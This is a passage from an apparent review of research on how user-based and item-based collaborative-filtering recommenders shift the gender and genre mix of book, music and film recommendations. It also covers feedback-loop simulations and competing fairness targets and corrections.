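The analysis uses log-odds, the logarithm of a share divided by the remainder. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. For each method, Ekstrand and colleagues fitted a line:

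log-odds of women authors in the list = b + s × log-odds of women authors in the history + random variation

With b = 0 and s = 1, each reader's list has the same mix as their history. A slope s above 1 would exaggerate each reader's existing lean, and a slope of 0 would give everyone the same mix. The intercept b is the lean in the list of a reader with an evenly split history.

Many readers have only a few books with a known author gender, and someone whose five books are all by women probably does not read only women. The model therefore treats each reader's books as draws from an underlying tendency, which it estimates from those books and from the spread across all readers. This pulls the estimates for readers with short histories towards the average. Without this step, chance variation in short histories would make the slopes look flatter than they are.

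The table gives the published averages and slopes. The last two columns apply the fitted lines to a reader whose history is 20% or 80% women authors.

| Data (average share of women authors in histories) | Method | Average share in lists | Slope (95% interval) | List of a 20% reader | List of an 80% reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCrossing, implicit (41.0%) | User-based | 39.9% | 0.66 (0.60 to 0.71) | 26% | 68% |
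| BookCrossing, implicit (41.0%) | Item-based | 46.5% | 0.66 (0.60 to 0.72) | 32% | 75% |
| BookCrossing, explicit (40.8%) | User-based | 43.5% | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) | 41% | 52% |
| BookCrossing, explicit (40.8%) | Item-based | 34.8% | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.16) | 32% | 40% |
| Amazon, implicit (36.6%) | User-based | 36.7% | 0.69 (0.65 to 0.73) | 25% | 70% |
| Amazon, implicit (36.6%) | Item-based | 38.9% | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | 25% | 78% |
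| Amazon, explicit (36.6%) | User-based | 31.5% | 0.32 (0.29 to 0.35) | 26% | 47% |
| Amazon, explicit (36.6%) | Item-based | 35.1% | 0.44 (0.40 to 0.48) | 27% | 56% |

The paper appears to have swapped the implicit and explicit columns in its Amazon averages. The fitted lines predict averages of about 37% and 39% for implicit data and 32% and 35% for explicit data, which match the printed figures only if the columns are swapped back, as they are in the table above.

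No slope reaches 1, so both methods passed on only part of each reader's lean, whereas on films they often amplified it. List length may be part of the reason, since these lists have 50 places instead of 10 and longer lists were less skewed in the synthetic experiments. Author gender is also a looser category than film genre. Readers probably choose books by subject and style, and the gender balance of their authors follows from those choices.

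Which method distorted more depends on the measure. Measured by the average, item-based recommendations moved further from the histories than user-based ones in three of the four comparisons. On BookCrossing, they moved by 5.5 points with implicit data and 6.0 with explicit data, compared with 1.1 and 2.7 for user-based recommendations. Measured by the slope, the item-based method kept more of each reader's lean in both Amazon comparisons, and the two methods were about equal on BookCrossing.

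A group average can hide the flattening. With implicit Amazon data, the user-based recommender barely changed the average share of women authors, from 36.6% to 36.7%, so bias disparity computed over all readers would be almost zero. But a reader with 80% women authors would typically get a list with 70%, and a reader with 20% would get one with 25%.

With implicit data, a reader whose history was evenly split between male and female authors would typically get slightly more men than women from the user-based method (46% women on BookCrossing, 47% on Amazon) and slightly more women than men from the item-based method (54% and 52% women). This resembles the worked calculation, where UserKNN kept the full advantage of the more popular category and summed item similarities kept only some of it. Across 50,000 recommendation slots on BookCrossing, the user-based method also recommended fewer different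 books than the item-based method (6,007 compared with 21,282).

With explicit data, the slopes fell to about half their size on Amazon and to at most a quarter on BookCrossing. A recommender that predicts star ratings can rank a book highly because a few neighbours loved it, even if the reader seldom picks that kind of book. The Amazon comparison is better controlled because both runs used the same 1,000 readers, while the BookCrossing runs used separate samples.

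Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) extended the work in a journal article with the same title. They also found that common collaborative filtering methods tend to pass on at least some of each reader's tendency to read or rate male or female authors. The methods differed in how strongly they did this and in how much the gender balance varied between lists.

The gender mix of authors in the data also changes over time. In *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025) studied records from the book site Goodreads for 2007 to 2017 and retrained four recommenders on successive two-year stretches of the data. The share of books by women among those that readers shelved or rated rose from around 30% in the early years to just over 50% by 2011, then stayed fairly stable. The share of women authors rose in all four recommenders' lists, and the item-based recommender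 had the highest share and the steadiest rise. The skew measured in a single snapshot would therefore depend on its date. The study leaves out the user-based method because it takes too much computing on a dataset with 876,000 users. That computing load may also explain why large recent comparisons of the two methods are scarce.

### Listeners and artists

In *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020), Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues set out to repeat Lin and colleagues' film study with music data. They used two collections from Last.fm, a service that logs what people play. LFM-1b has more than a billion plays by over 120,000 users, and LFM-360k has the listening histories of about 360,000 people from autumn 2008. Listeners had stated their own gender, and nearly three quarters of those in the analysis were men. Men also made up about 82% of the artists with a known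 gender. Only around a fifth of listeners had a share of male artists below 80%.

The test on music data covered one user-based method, one factorisation method (NMF) and two simple baselines. It included no item-based method, so it cannot show which of the two nearest-neighbour approaches distorts more.

The user-based method and NMF both raised the share of male artists for men and for women, by nearly the same amount. Recommending the most popular artists to everyone raised it much further. The shift was larger for men in LFM-1b but larger for women in LFM-360k. Shakespeare and colleagues consider the LFM-360k result consistent with the film study, but since the two collections come from the same service and gave opposite results, the evidence that women lose more is weak.

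The test's design keeps the shifts small. The researchers hid ten artists from each listener's history and had the recommender pick five of them. If eight of the ten are men, a list of five must contain three, four or five men. The bias disparity for male artists can then only fall between −0.25 and +0.25, however strongly the method favours men. The popularity baseline seems to have picked from the whole catalogue, where this limit doesn't apply. Its precision, the share of its picks that were relevant, was 0.010, against 0.676 for the user-based method. The gap between the baseline and the other methods therefore probably overstates how much personalisation protects female artists.

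In a second experiment, Shakespeare and colleagues kept only listeners for whom women made up more than 60% of artists, about 100 people from LFM-1b and 400 from LFM-360k. For these listeners, the recommendations raised the share of female artists and lowered that of men. The user-based method amplified whichever preference was in the majority, while NMF stayed closest to the listeners' own mix. The samples are much smaller than the first experiment's 12,000 or so listeners, but the reversal fits the mechanism in the worked calculation, which depends on which taste dominates the data, whatever the two labels are.

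Repeat listening creates a problem that is mostly absent from film and book data. A MovieLens user rates a film once, but a listener may play one artist a thousand times. Shakespeare and colleagues trained on the logarithm of each listener's total plays per artist, but their preference ratio counts every artist once. If a listener plays eight male artists occasionally and two female artists constantly, the preference ratio for women is 20%, although women get most of the plays. A recommended list of five that includes both women has a 40% share of women and a bias disparity of +1.00, even though it matches what the listener plays.

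In music, it can also make sense to recommend familiar artists, whereas the recommenders in the film tests suggested only unseen films. How a recommender ranks artists a person already plays shows little about which new artists it would recommend.

### How sparse the data are

The book data are far sparser than the film and Yelp samples. About 0.004% of the possible reader–book pairs in BookCrossing have an entry, and about 0.0001% in the Amazon data, where the average account has fewer than three ratings. Researchers have explained similar results by opposite features of their data. Mansoury and colleagues attribute the success of neighbourhood methods on Yelp to dense data and heavy raters. Ekstrand and colleagues also found that neighbourhood methods did better than classical matrix factorisation, but they blame factorisation's poor accuracy on sparse data. With implicit data, their factorisation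 model recommended only 140 different books to 1,000 BookCrossing readers, and books by women filled only 13% of an average list.

The type of factorisation model fits the accuracy results better than data density does. Most of the factorisation models that did poorly on films, Yelp and books were designed to predict star ratings. Those designed for records of choices (implicit data) did better. On the dense film data, BPR beat both nearest-neighbour methods, and on Goodreads a factorisation model for implicit data was the most accurate of the four methods, ahead of the item-based one.

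Density should still affect how the majority's taste spreads. On a dense table, nearly everyone shares some items with everyone else, and the worked calculation showed how a woman with even tastes then ends up with mostly male neighbours. On a sparse table, most pairs of readers have no book in common. The few people who qualify as neighbours have read the same unusual titles, so they are more likely to share the reader's taste. This could explain why each reader's lean survived fairly well in the implicit book data, but it remains a conjecture because none of these studies tested it by thinning out a dense dataset.

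### Missing and binary labels

Many items in the book and music datasets have no gender label. BookCrossing has one for about 56% of its rated books, Goodreads for 38% of its books and Amazon for 27%. The music researchers took artists' gender from the open encyclopedia MusicBrainz and could label only 27% of artists in LFM-1b and 31% in LFM-360k. They then removed listeners with more than a quarter of their artists unlabelled. These listeners probably like obscure music.

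Missing labels can also distort a comparison between the two methods. If an item-based recommender suggests more obscure books, fewer books on its lists will have a known author gender. Ekstrand and colleagues calculate the share in a list as the number of books by women plus one, divided by the number of labelled books plus two. A list with 9 books by women out of 50 labelled books gets 19% instead of 18%, while a list with 1 out of 5 gets 29% instead of 20%. Lists with few labels therefore look more balanced than they are, which could flatten the slope for whichever method recommends more obscure books.

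The gender labels also correlate with other differences between artists. In the music data, a band is labelled with the gender of most of its members, and bands with equal numbers of men and women are excluded. The five most-played female artists in LFM-1b are all solo performers, including Rihanna and Björk, while the five most-played male artists are all groups, including Radiohead and Metallica. A shift towards male artists is therefore partly a shift from solo singers to bands, and the recommender may be responding to musical style.

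All of these studies sort people into men and women only. The library directory behind the book data has no other category, and Ekstrand and colleagues note that it leaves out or misgenders authors of other genders. Shakespeare and colleagues dropped artists of other genders because there were too few to analyse. None of the results apply to people of other genders. Because most of the labelled artists are men, the same shift gives a much smaller bias disparity for male artists than for female ones.

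### Age, country and other groups

No published study appears to measure how both methods change the mix of categories for groups defined by age, country or ethnicity. Shakespeare and colleagues point out that Last.fm's users come mostly from Western countries, so their results may not hold elsewhere. They also cite work by Ekstrand and others, which found that larger gender groups do not always get the most useful recommendations. That work concerns accuracy, and a group can get accurate recommendations with a distorted mix of categories, or inaccurate ones with an undistorted mix.

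Recent work has moved to other models and groupings. *Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025) groups Yelp users by how active they are, which avoids guessing gender from names. Compared with an earlier model called DiffuRec, its new model cut the share of recommendations from one leading business category by 11.3% for active users but had no obvious effect for inactive users. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a study in which every personalised method increased popularity bias for women except SLIM, a model that learns its item weights from data. *Unmasking gender bias in recommendation systems and enhancing category-aware fairness*, by Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, also deals with gender and item categories and is cited in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026).

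The table compares the results with those for films. "Distorted more" refers to the shift in a group's average mix. The last column gives the effect on individual readers where Ekstrand and colleagues measured it.

| Dataset and study | Group | Category | Distorted more | Individual leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films, Tsintzou | Men and women | Action and romance | UserKNN, for both | Not measured |
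| MovieLens films, Lin and colleagues | Men and women | Action and romance | ItemKNN for women, UserKNN slightly for men | Not measured |
| Yelp, Mansoury and colleagues | Men and women, from names | Business categories | No ranking of UserKNN and ItemKNN | Not measured |
| BookCrossing, implicit, Ekstrand and colleagues | All readers | Author's gender | Item-based | Flattened about equally |
| BookCrossing, explicit, Ekstrand and colleagues | All readers | Author's gender | Item-based | Flattened about equally |
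| Amazon books, implicit, Ekstrand and colleagues | All readers | Author's gender | Item-based, by a small margin | Flattened more by user-based |
| Amazon books, explicit, Ekstrand and colleagues | All readers | Author's gender | User-based | Flattened more by user-based |
| Goodreads, Vaez Barenji and colleagues | All readers | Author's gender | Only item-based tested | Not measured |
| Last.fm, both collections, Shakespeare and colleagues | Men and women | Artist's gender | Only user-based tested | Not measured |

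## What happens when recommendations become new ratings

All the tests so far ran a recommender once on a fixed set of choices. A live service records what people do with its suggestions and uses those records to make the next ones. One round of this feedback loop has four steps:

1. The recommender computes similarities from the table of choices and gives each person a list.
2. Each person accepts some of the items.
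3. The service adds the accepted items to the table as new choices.
4. The recommender recomputes the similarities from the larger table and makes new lists.

A group's preference ratio after one round is a weighted average. Suppose members have n choices each, with a share p in some category, and each accepts a items from lists with a share q in that category. If the accepted items have the same mix as the lists, then:

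new ratio = (n × p + a × q) ÷ (n + a)

As recommendations become new ratings, the ratio in the ratings moves towards the ratio in the recommendation lists. The change is slower when users have long rating histories. It stops when the ratio in the lists (q) equals the ratio in the ratings (p), which is also when bias disparity is zero.

The fourth step can speed this up by changing q. In the synthetic data with two equal groups and opposite preference ratios of 0.7, two members of the same group share 2.9 items on average, and members of different groups share 2.1. If everyone accepts eight items spread evenly over their favoured category, those averages rise to 4.1 and 2.6, and about 86 of a user's 100 nearest neighbours come from their own group, up from 74.

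### Five rounds on synthetic choices

Tsintzou ran the loop for five rounds with each of the four methods on two equal groups with opposite tastes. In the simulation, a user's probability of accepting each of the ten recommendations is the item's score divided by the top score. The user therefore always accepts the top item and has a 75% chance of accepting an item with three quarters of the top item's score.

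Weak preferences shrank over the rounds and strong ones grew. In the short paper, where UserKNN used K = 50, Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas found that a preference ratio of 0.6 stayed roughly constant. The table shows why, using the one-round list shares calculated earlier for UserKNN with K = 100. It assumes that each person starts with 50 choices and accepts eight recommendations per round.

| Starting ratio | Favoured category's share of lists | Ratio after one round | Ratio after five rounds, if the lists stay the same |
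|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 58% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | about 95% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Recomputing the similarities would make the lists more one-sided, but the data would change much more slowly. For a group starting at 0.7, even completely one-sided lists would give only 0.83 after five rounds.

ItemKNN drifted most, and Tsintzou calls it the most vulnerable of the four in the long term. This is surprising because UserKNN and ItemKNN had almost identical one-round curves on these data. The loop breaks the symmetry between users and items that made the curves match, because each user gains a similar number of choices in a round while some items gain many viewers and others none. Tsintzou instead points to the other experiments, where ItemKNN also tended to polarise groups.

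The selected-only variant of ItemKNN drifted least. Its bias disparity fell over the rounds and, for strong leans, appeared to be zero after the fourth. If bias disparity compares each round's lists with the data used to produce them, the data had stopped shifting by then but kept the lean gained in earlier rounds.

Tsintzou links these differences to the number of items that users accepted. With UserKNN and selected-only ItemKNN, users accepted more than eight of ten recommendations in the first round but only about six in the fifth. With the other two methods, they accepted more than eight in every round. The drop in acceptances can explain only a little of the difference. A group that started at 0.7 and received completely one-sided lists would reach 0.82 if acceptances fell steadily from eight to six, and 0.83 if they stayed at eight. The lists from selected-only ItemKNN must also have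 become less skewed relative to the data, and the thesis does not explain why.

### Five rounds on film ratings

Tsintzou then ran the same loop on the 1,259 heavy raters from MovieLens. Men's bias for action films grew, while women's bias for romance usually shrank, as UserKNN and the other methods drew them towards action. ItemKNN instead increased both biases, which drove the two groups apart.

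The thesis shows these results as curves. The estimates below indicate how large the changes should be, assuming eight acceptances per round and the same one-round lists in every round.

| Method | Women's action share, start → after five rounds | Men's action share, start → after five rounds | Gap, start → after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 50% → 55% | 72% → 76% | 22 → 21 points |
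| UserKNN, selected-only | 50% → 52% | 72% → 75% | 22 → 23 points |
| ItemKNN | 50% → 46% | 72% → 72% | 22 → 26 points |
| ItemKNN, selected-only | 50% → 59% | 72% → 76% | 22 → 16 points |

The changes are small because these people had about 164 ratings each, so 40 accepted films make up only a fifth of the enlarged history. In the synthetic data they would make up 44%.

Long histories also weaken one of Tsintzou's conclusions. Runs with 981 men and with 278 men showed no significant difference, which seems to rule out the number of men as a cause. But UserKNN's one-round lists for women were 74% action with 981 men and 69% with 278. After five rounds, this five-point gap in the lists becomes a gap of about one point in the histories, too small to notice on a chart.

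### Twenty rounds with three recommenders

Mansoury and four co-authors ran a longer simulation in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), with 20 rounds on the whole MovieLens 1M release. They tested three recommenders: UserKNN on star ratings with K = 50, the factorisation method BPR, and a list of the most popular films the person had not seen. They did not test an item-based method. Mansoury's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), repeats the simulation with the same three recommenders.

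In this simulation, the probability that a person accepts a film depends on its place in the list instead of its score. It equals e^(α × rank), where α is negative. The paper gives neither α nor the length of the lists, which together determine how many films a person accepts on average. With ten recommendations, a person would accept about six if α were −0.1 but only one or two if it were −0.5. The 20 rounds could therefore involve more or fewer new choices than Tsintzou's five.

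The simulation also generates a star rating for each accepted film. The printed formula multiplies the film's average rating by the standard deviation of the person's ratings, adds the person's average and some random noise, and limits the result to the scale of 1 to 5. For someone who averages 3.6 stars with a standard deviation of 1, a film that averages 3.5 comes out at 7.1 before noise, so it would almost always get 5 stars. Perhaps the code used a standardised film average. If it didn't, UserKNN was trained on simulated people who gave very high ratings to nearly everything they accepted.

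The team calculated the share of men's and women's ratings that went to each of 18 genres. They then measured the difference between the two distributions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. For example, with only two genres, if men's ratings split 72/28 and women's split 50/50, the divergence is 0.10. If women's ratings moved to 60/40, the divergence would fall to 0.03.

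The distance fell sharply with all three recommenders. Women's mix moved towards the whole population's initial mix, and men's moved slightly away from it. Women's individual profiles also ended up further from their starting points than men's. The average popularity of the recommended films rose, most steeply with BPR, and the lists covered less of the catalogue.

Mansoury and his co-authors attribute the shift in women's profiles to men's dominance of the ratings, which is plausible because men gave 75% of them. But they did not vary the size of the groups, and women also had shorter histories, averaging 144 ratings against men's 174. If each accepted 20 recommended films, those films would then make up 12% of an average woman's profile and 10% of a man's, so the same recommendations would change hers more. Part of the convergence is also mechanical, because the most-popular recommender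 gives everyone nearly the same films, and adding the same films to two profiles of similar length usually brings their genre mixes closer together.

The paper also gives a formal argument that popularity bias must grow. If recommended items are more popular than those in the data by θ, adding them raises the data's average popularity, and the next recommendations start from that higher average. This assumes that θ stays positive in every round. Daniil and colleagues found UserKNN settings that recommended less popular films than people had already rated, and for those settings the same argument implies that average popularity would fall.

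In both Tsintzou's runs and this one, UserKNN moves women towards the films men watch. The gap between the groups should have stayed about the same among Tsintzou's heavy raters, but it shrank sharply here. The two simulations used different people, genres, kinds of rating and acceptance rules, any of which could explain the difference.

### What happened on the live service

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), summarised in Nguyen (2014), used logs from the MovieLens site to study what people did with real recommendations. The study discarded each person's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, to exclude films people had watched before joining. It divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags that users had attached to the films to measure how similar the films in each block were. It then compared people who took recommendations in at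 least half of their blocks with people who never took any.

Both the recommendations and the films people rated became narrower over time, but the narrowing was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for people who ignored them. Nguyen concluded that tastes naturally narrow as they develop and that a recommender can slow this.

MovieLens almost certainly used an item-based recommender at that time. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015), in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, state that item-based filtering was the site's only method until November 2014, when it began to let people switch. They don't say when the site adopted it, so the oldest logs could come from another kind of recommender. The item-based recommender on the new site predicted star ratings from up to 20 similar films, then ranked films by a blend of 90% predicted rating and 10% recent popularity,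 which differs from both of Tsintzou's formulas.

Nguyen's account compares followers with ignorers but includes no comparison of men and women. So the study does not show whether item-based recommendations moved men and women further apart, as ItemKNN did in Tsintzou's simulation, or closer together. People also chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with.

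Even without those problems, the finding would be compatible with the simulations, because variety within one person's history is different from the distance between groups. Suppose a woman has rated 80 romances and 20 action films, then accepts 20 recommendations, 15 of them action films. Her action share rises from 20% to 29%, which makes her history both more varied and closer to the men's.

*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of mismatch throughout the literature on "filter bubbles", the idea that personalisation traps people in a narrow range of content. It sorted 40 empirical studies into three types, according to whether the bubble lay in what the algorithm shows, in a narrowing of what people do, or in the reinforcement of existing preferences. Nguyen's analysis of the ratings is about behaviour, while one-round bias disparity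 is about what the algorithm shows.

### Do people accept what scores highest?

Tsintzou's acceptance rule compares an item's score only with the top score on the same list, so a person offered ten equally scored films from a genre they dislike would accept all ten. Acceptance also varies with the number of neighbours, K, even when the simulated users' tastes stay the same. Users accepted about seven of UserKNN's ten recommendations when K was 50 and more than eight in the first round when K was 100, probably because scores at the top of the list are closer together with more neighbours.

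Real viewers seem much harder to predict. Ekstrand and colleagues held back each person's five latest ratings and checked whether MovieLens's algorithms would have put any of those films in a list of 24. More than two thirds of the lists contained none of them. People had not necessarily seen these lists, so this doesn't directly measure acceptance, but it is far from an acceptance rate of eight films in ten. The median person in that study had 354 ratings, so 40 new ones would make up only a tenth of their history.

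People also care about more than an item's score. In the dissertation *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), Nguyen found that the number of recommendations people took up was strongly related to their satisfaction with the popularity and serendipity, or pleasant surprise, of the site's suggestions. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that people find a recommender useless when its suggestions are too narrow. If so, people would accept fewer items as the lists became more one-sided, which would slow the feedback loop.

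A different acceptance rule would not necessarily change the direction, though, because nobody can accept a romance from a list that contains only action films. It matters more how often people choose films without the recommender, through search, friends or the cinema, and both simulations leave this out.

The weighted average can also include choices that members make on their own. Suppose a group has a true preference of 0.7 and its lists are completely one-sided. If every new choice comes from the lists, the group's recorded ratio keeps rising towards 1. If members make one choice of their own for each item they accept, the ratio can never exceed 0.85, halfway between their taste and the lists. After five rounds, each with eight accepted items and eight of the members' own choices, the ratio would be 0.79, compared with 0.83 from the accepted items alone. In both cases, the new ratings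 change the record without changing the group's taste, a distinction that Mansoury and his co-authors also make about their own results.

People can also change the recommender. When MovieLens let users switch between recommenders, 748 of 3,005 did so, and 72% of those settled on a different method from the one they had been assigned. A factorisation method was the most popular choice, with item-based filtering close behind.

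### Users who try to change the recommendations

Some people choose items to influence what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, for this reason. Book lovers on TikTok, for example, have organised to promote marginalised authors.

The paper models a majority who like popular items and a minority who like niche ones. The recommender compresses everyone's ratings into a few broad patterns. When it can keep only the strongest, it loses the minority's taste and recommends popular items to them. If enough majority users rate a niche item highly, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep, and the minority gets better recommendations. If majority users do this too much, the recommender starts to treat them as members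 of the minority.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on Goodreads data with a small language model trained to recommend books. In the altered data, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added niche books to their records. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. A campaign that large would be hard to organise, and the experiment covers one round of training rather than repeated rounds.

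They did not test nearest-neighbour methods, but the invented film service with 800 men and 200 women suggests what would happen. Under UserKNN with K = 100, about 80 of a woman's neighbours are men, an average romance film has 3.4 supporters among her neighbours, and a film needs about 12 to reach her top ten. If 15% of the men added one romance film to their histories, it would have about 15 supporters and appear on most women's and most men's lists. Under ItemKNN the campaign would have little effect on her recommendations, because a film's score for her averages 0.05 whichever films are its neighbours, as the worked calculation showed.

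## Which result would be fair, and what corrections achieve

Correcting a recommender requires a target, and researchers disagree about which one is right. Bias disparity is zero when a group's recommendations match its history, so using this measure makes that match the target. Other researchers aim for the same mix of categories in every group's lists, or for lists that are equally accurate for every group. Rampisela writes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that fairness has no universal definition, even within this field.

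### The same mix for every group

Under demographic parity, each category would make up the same share of men's and women's recommendations. The case for this target is strongest where recommendations affect access to opportunities such as jobs. A woman cannot apply for management posts she never sees, whatever she clicked on in the past. Tsintzou cites a 2016 newspaper report that LinkedIn's search suggested "Andrew" to people looking for "Andrea", but not "Andrea" to people looking for "Andrew".

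Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, object that tastes differ between groups. They argue that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to gender, race or age, and that enforcing it elsewhere may badly damage the recommendations. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that recommenders personalise partly by using group preferences.

Giving everyone the same mix of films satisfies parity whatever the mix is, but the choice of mix determines which group's recommendations move further from its past ratings. In the MovieLens extract, action films make up 72% of men's ratings and 50% of women's. The average over all 1,259 people is about 67%, so a common mix at that level would move women, who are the minority, 17 points from their history and men only 5. A common mix at the catalogue's 52% would move men 20 points and women 2.

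### A mix that matches the history

Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, proposed that each person's list should proportionally reflect their own past interests. Someone who watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with about 70% romances. Without this requirement, a recommender tuned for accuracy tends to crowd out the smaller interest, as happened in the synthetic experiments at a preference ratio of 0.7. Calibration allows groups to receive different recommendations but counts amplifying their existing differences as an error.

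The weakness of matching recommendations to a user's history is that people choose from what they were shown and encouraged to try. Yao and Huang call this observation bias and simulate it in course recommendations. In their simulation, women who enjoy science and technology (STEM) subjects like 80% of STEM courses, while men who do not enjoy STEM like 20%. Yet the women have a 40% chance of rating any given STEM course and those men have a 50% chance, to imitate how advisers steer students. If STEM courses are a third of the catalogue, they make up 44% of these women's recorded courses and 56% of these men's. A recommender that used only the 0/1 record of which courses students rated, and matched it perfectly, would show more STEM to the men who dislike it than to the women who like it.

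The probabilities are invented, so they do not measure how much real records mislead. Recommenders can also make those records more misleading. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated recommenders trained on the choices of people who had already received recommendations. In the simulations, people's behaviour became more alike, but the recommendations became no more useful.

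### Equal accuracy

A third group of researchers asks whether recommendations are equally good for everyone, whatever their mix. *The Demographics of Cool* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2017) found that several methods were more accurate for dominant groups. *All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and others, 2018), a larger study, found differences in usefulness between men and women on two datasets and between age groups on one. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) reproduced those results and found better recommendations for people from countries with more users in the data. How much people used the service and how popular their choices were both strongly predicted accuracy, and both varied between groups, so an accuracy gap between men and women may come partly from a difference in activity.

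Yao and Huang propose four measures of unequal accuracy, each comparing two groups' average prediction errors item by item. If a system predicts women's ratings half a point too low and men's half a point too high, the value measure, which keeps the direction of the errors, gives 1.0. The absolute measure, which ignores direction, gives 0 because both errors are equally large. Of the other two, one counts only underestimates and the other only overestimates. In their simulation, unequal group sizes and observation bias each made a factorisation model less fair by all four measures, and the two together were worse. They did not test nearest-neighbour methods.

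Tsintzou objects that equal errors do not prevent amplification, because recommendations that are equally skewed for both groups still count as fair under these measures. Measuring fairness by equal accuracy can also favour a bad recommender. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, tested seven recommenders on four datasets. On one dataset of short videos, ItemKNN found at least one relevant video for only 4% of users, against 12% for UserKNN. ItemKNN was the least accurate method there but scored as the fairest by their new measure, since a method that fails nearly everybody leaves little room for differences.

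### The film ratings under each target

The four nearest-neighbour methods in Tsintzou's film test rank differently depending on the target. The table uses the published shares of action films in men's and women's recommendation lists.

| Method | Gap between men and women | Women's distance from their history | Men's distance from their history |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 18 points | 24 points | 20 points |
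| UserKNN, selected-only | 27 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| ItemKNN | 43 points | 19 points | 2 points |
| ItemKNN, selected-only | 6 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The selected-only variant of ItemKNN comes closest to giving men and women the same mix of genres. But its recommendations for women are the furthest from what they chose, because it gives nearly everybody action films. ItemKNN itself matches men's history almost perfectly and produces the widest gap between men and women.

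The film studies did not publish accuracy separately for men and women, so this example of the third target is invented. Suppose a man watches 20% of the action films and 10% of the romances on his list, while a woman watches 15% of each genre on hers.

| Target | Women's action share | Men's action share | Films a woman watches, out of 10 | Films a man watches, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix, at the overall average | 67% | 67% | 1.50 | 1.67 |
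| Match each group's history | 50% | 72% | 1.50 | 1.72 |
| Equal accuracy | Any | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Equalising accuracy makes men's lists worse without improving women's. Giving everybody an even split would satisfy both parity and equal accuracy in this example, but only because of the numbers chosen, and it would still move men's lists 22 percentage points away from their history.

In *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization*, Cissé and Mouhoub (2026) built single lists for a whole population. This is the most extreme form of parity, because everyone gets the same list. On data from the dating site libimseti.cz, neither their method nor ordinary voting rules reduced the gap between men's and women's satisfaction. They connect this result with Yao and Huang's argument that parity can be the wrong target when tastes differ.

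### Films, clothes and job adverts

For films and clothes, matching a person's history seems the best default, because past choices are reasonable evidence of what they like and a poor mix does them little harm. Job records are weaker evidence and missing a post does more harm, so a job site has good reason to depart from the history, though this doesn't make an identical mix right for every occupation. Underestimation unfairness fits the problem best of Yao and Huang's measures. They recommend it where a missing recommendation does more harm than an extra one, such as when a top student never hears of a subject they would excel in. Using it requires some evidence of interest or ability besides past clicks.

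In *Algorithms Are Not Neutral* (2022), Catherine Stinson, a co-author of the 2021 study of accuracy, argues that collaborative filtering has biases of its own as well as passing on those in the data: it serves newcomers poorly, favours popular items and makes recommendations more alike. Researchers usually treat these as statistical faults, but they can result in discrimination because people at the edges of a dataset are often marginalised in society.

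The film results support the first half of her argument. The same ratings produced lists for women with between 31% and 96% action films, depending on the formula, so the formula must contribute to the result. Whether the outcome is discriminatory depends on the target and on what the service recommends, and no formula can be called neutral without some target.

### Swapping items on the finished list

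Tsintzou's two corrections, GULM and MULM, change the recommender's output without changing the recommender. Both replace items from the over-recommended category until the group's preference ratio in the lists equals the ratio in its history. This takes about n × r × (q − p) swaps, where n is the group's size, r the list length, q the ratio in the lists and p the ratio in the history. Correcting UserKNN on the film data would replace about a quarter of the women's recommendations and a fifth of the men's.

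For each person, the algorithms pair the lowest-scored action film on the list with the highest-scored romance not on it, then the next lowest with the next highest, and so on. Swapping a pair lowers the list's total score by the difference between the two films' scores. Suppose Hana and Ines each have a list of four films, and each has chosen action films and romances equally often.

| | Hana | Ines |
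|---|---|---|
| Scores of action films on the list | 0.60, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 |
| Score of the romance on the list | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Best romances off the list | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.44, 0.40 |
| Cost of the first swap | 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02 | 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06 |
| Cost of the second swap | 0.42 − 0.37 = 0.05 | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 |

Six of their eight recommendations are action films, so a 50% ratio takes two swaps. GULM (Group Utility Loss Minimization) makes the swaps that reduce the group's total utility least. Both are in Hana's recommendations, for a total loss of 0.07. MULM (Maximum User Utility Loss Minimization) keeps the largest loss for any one person as small as possible. After Hana's first swap, a second would bring her loss to 0.07, while a first swap for Ines would bring hers to 0.06, so MULM makes the second swap for Ines. The total loss rises to 0.08, but nobody loses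 more than 0.06.

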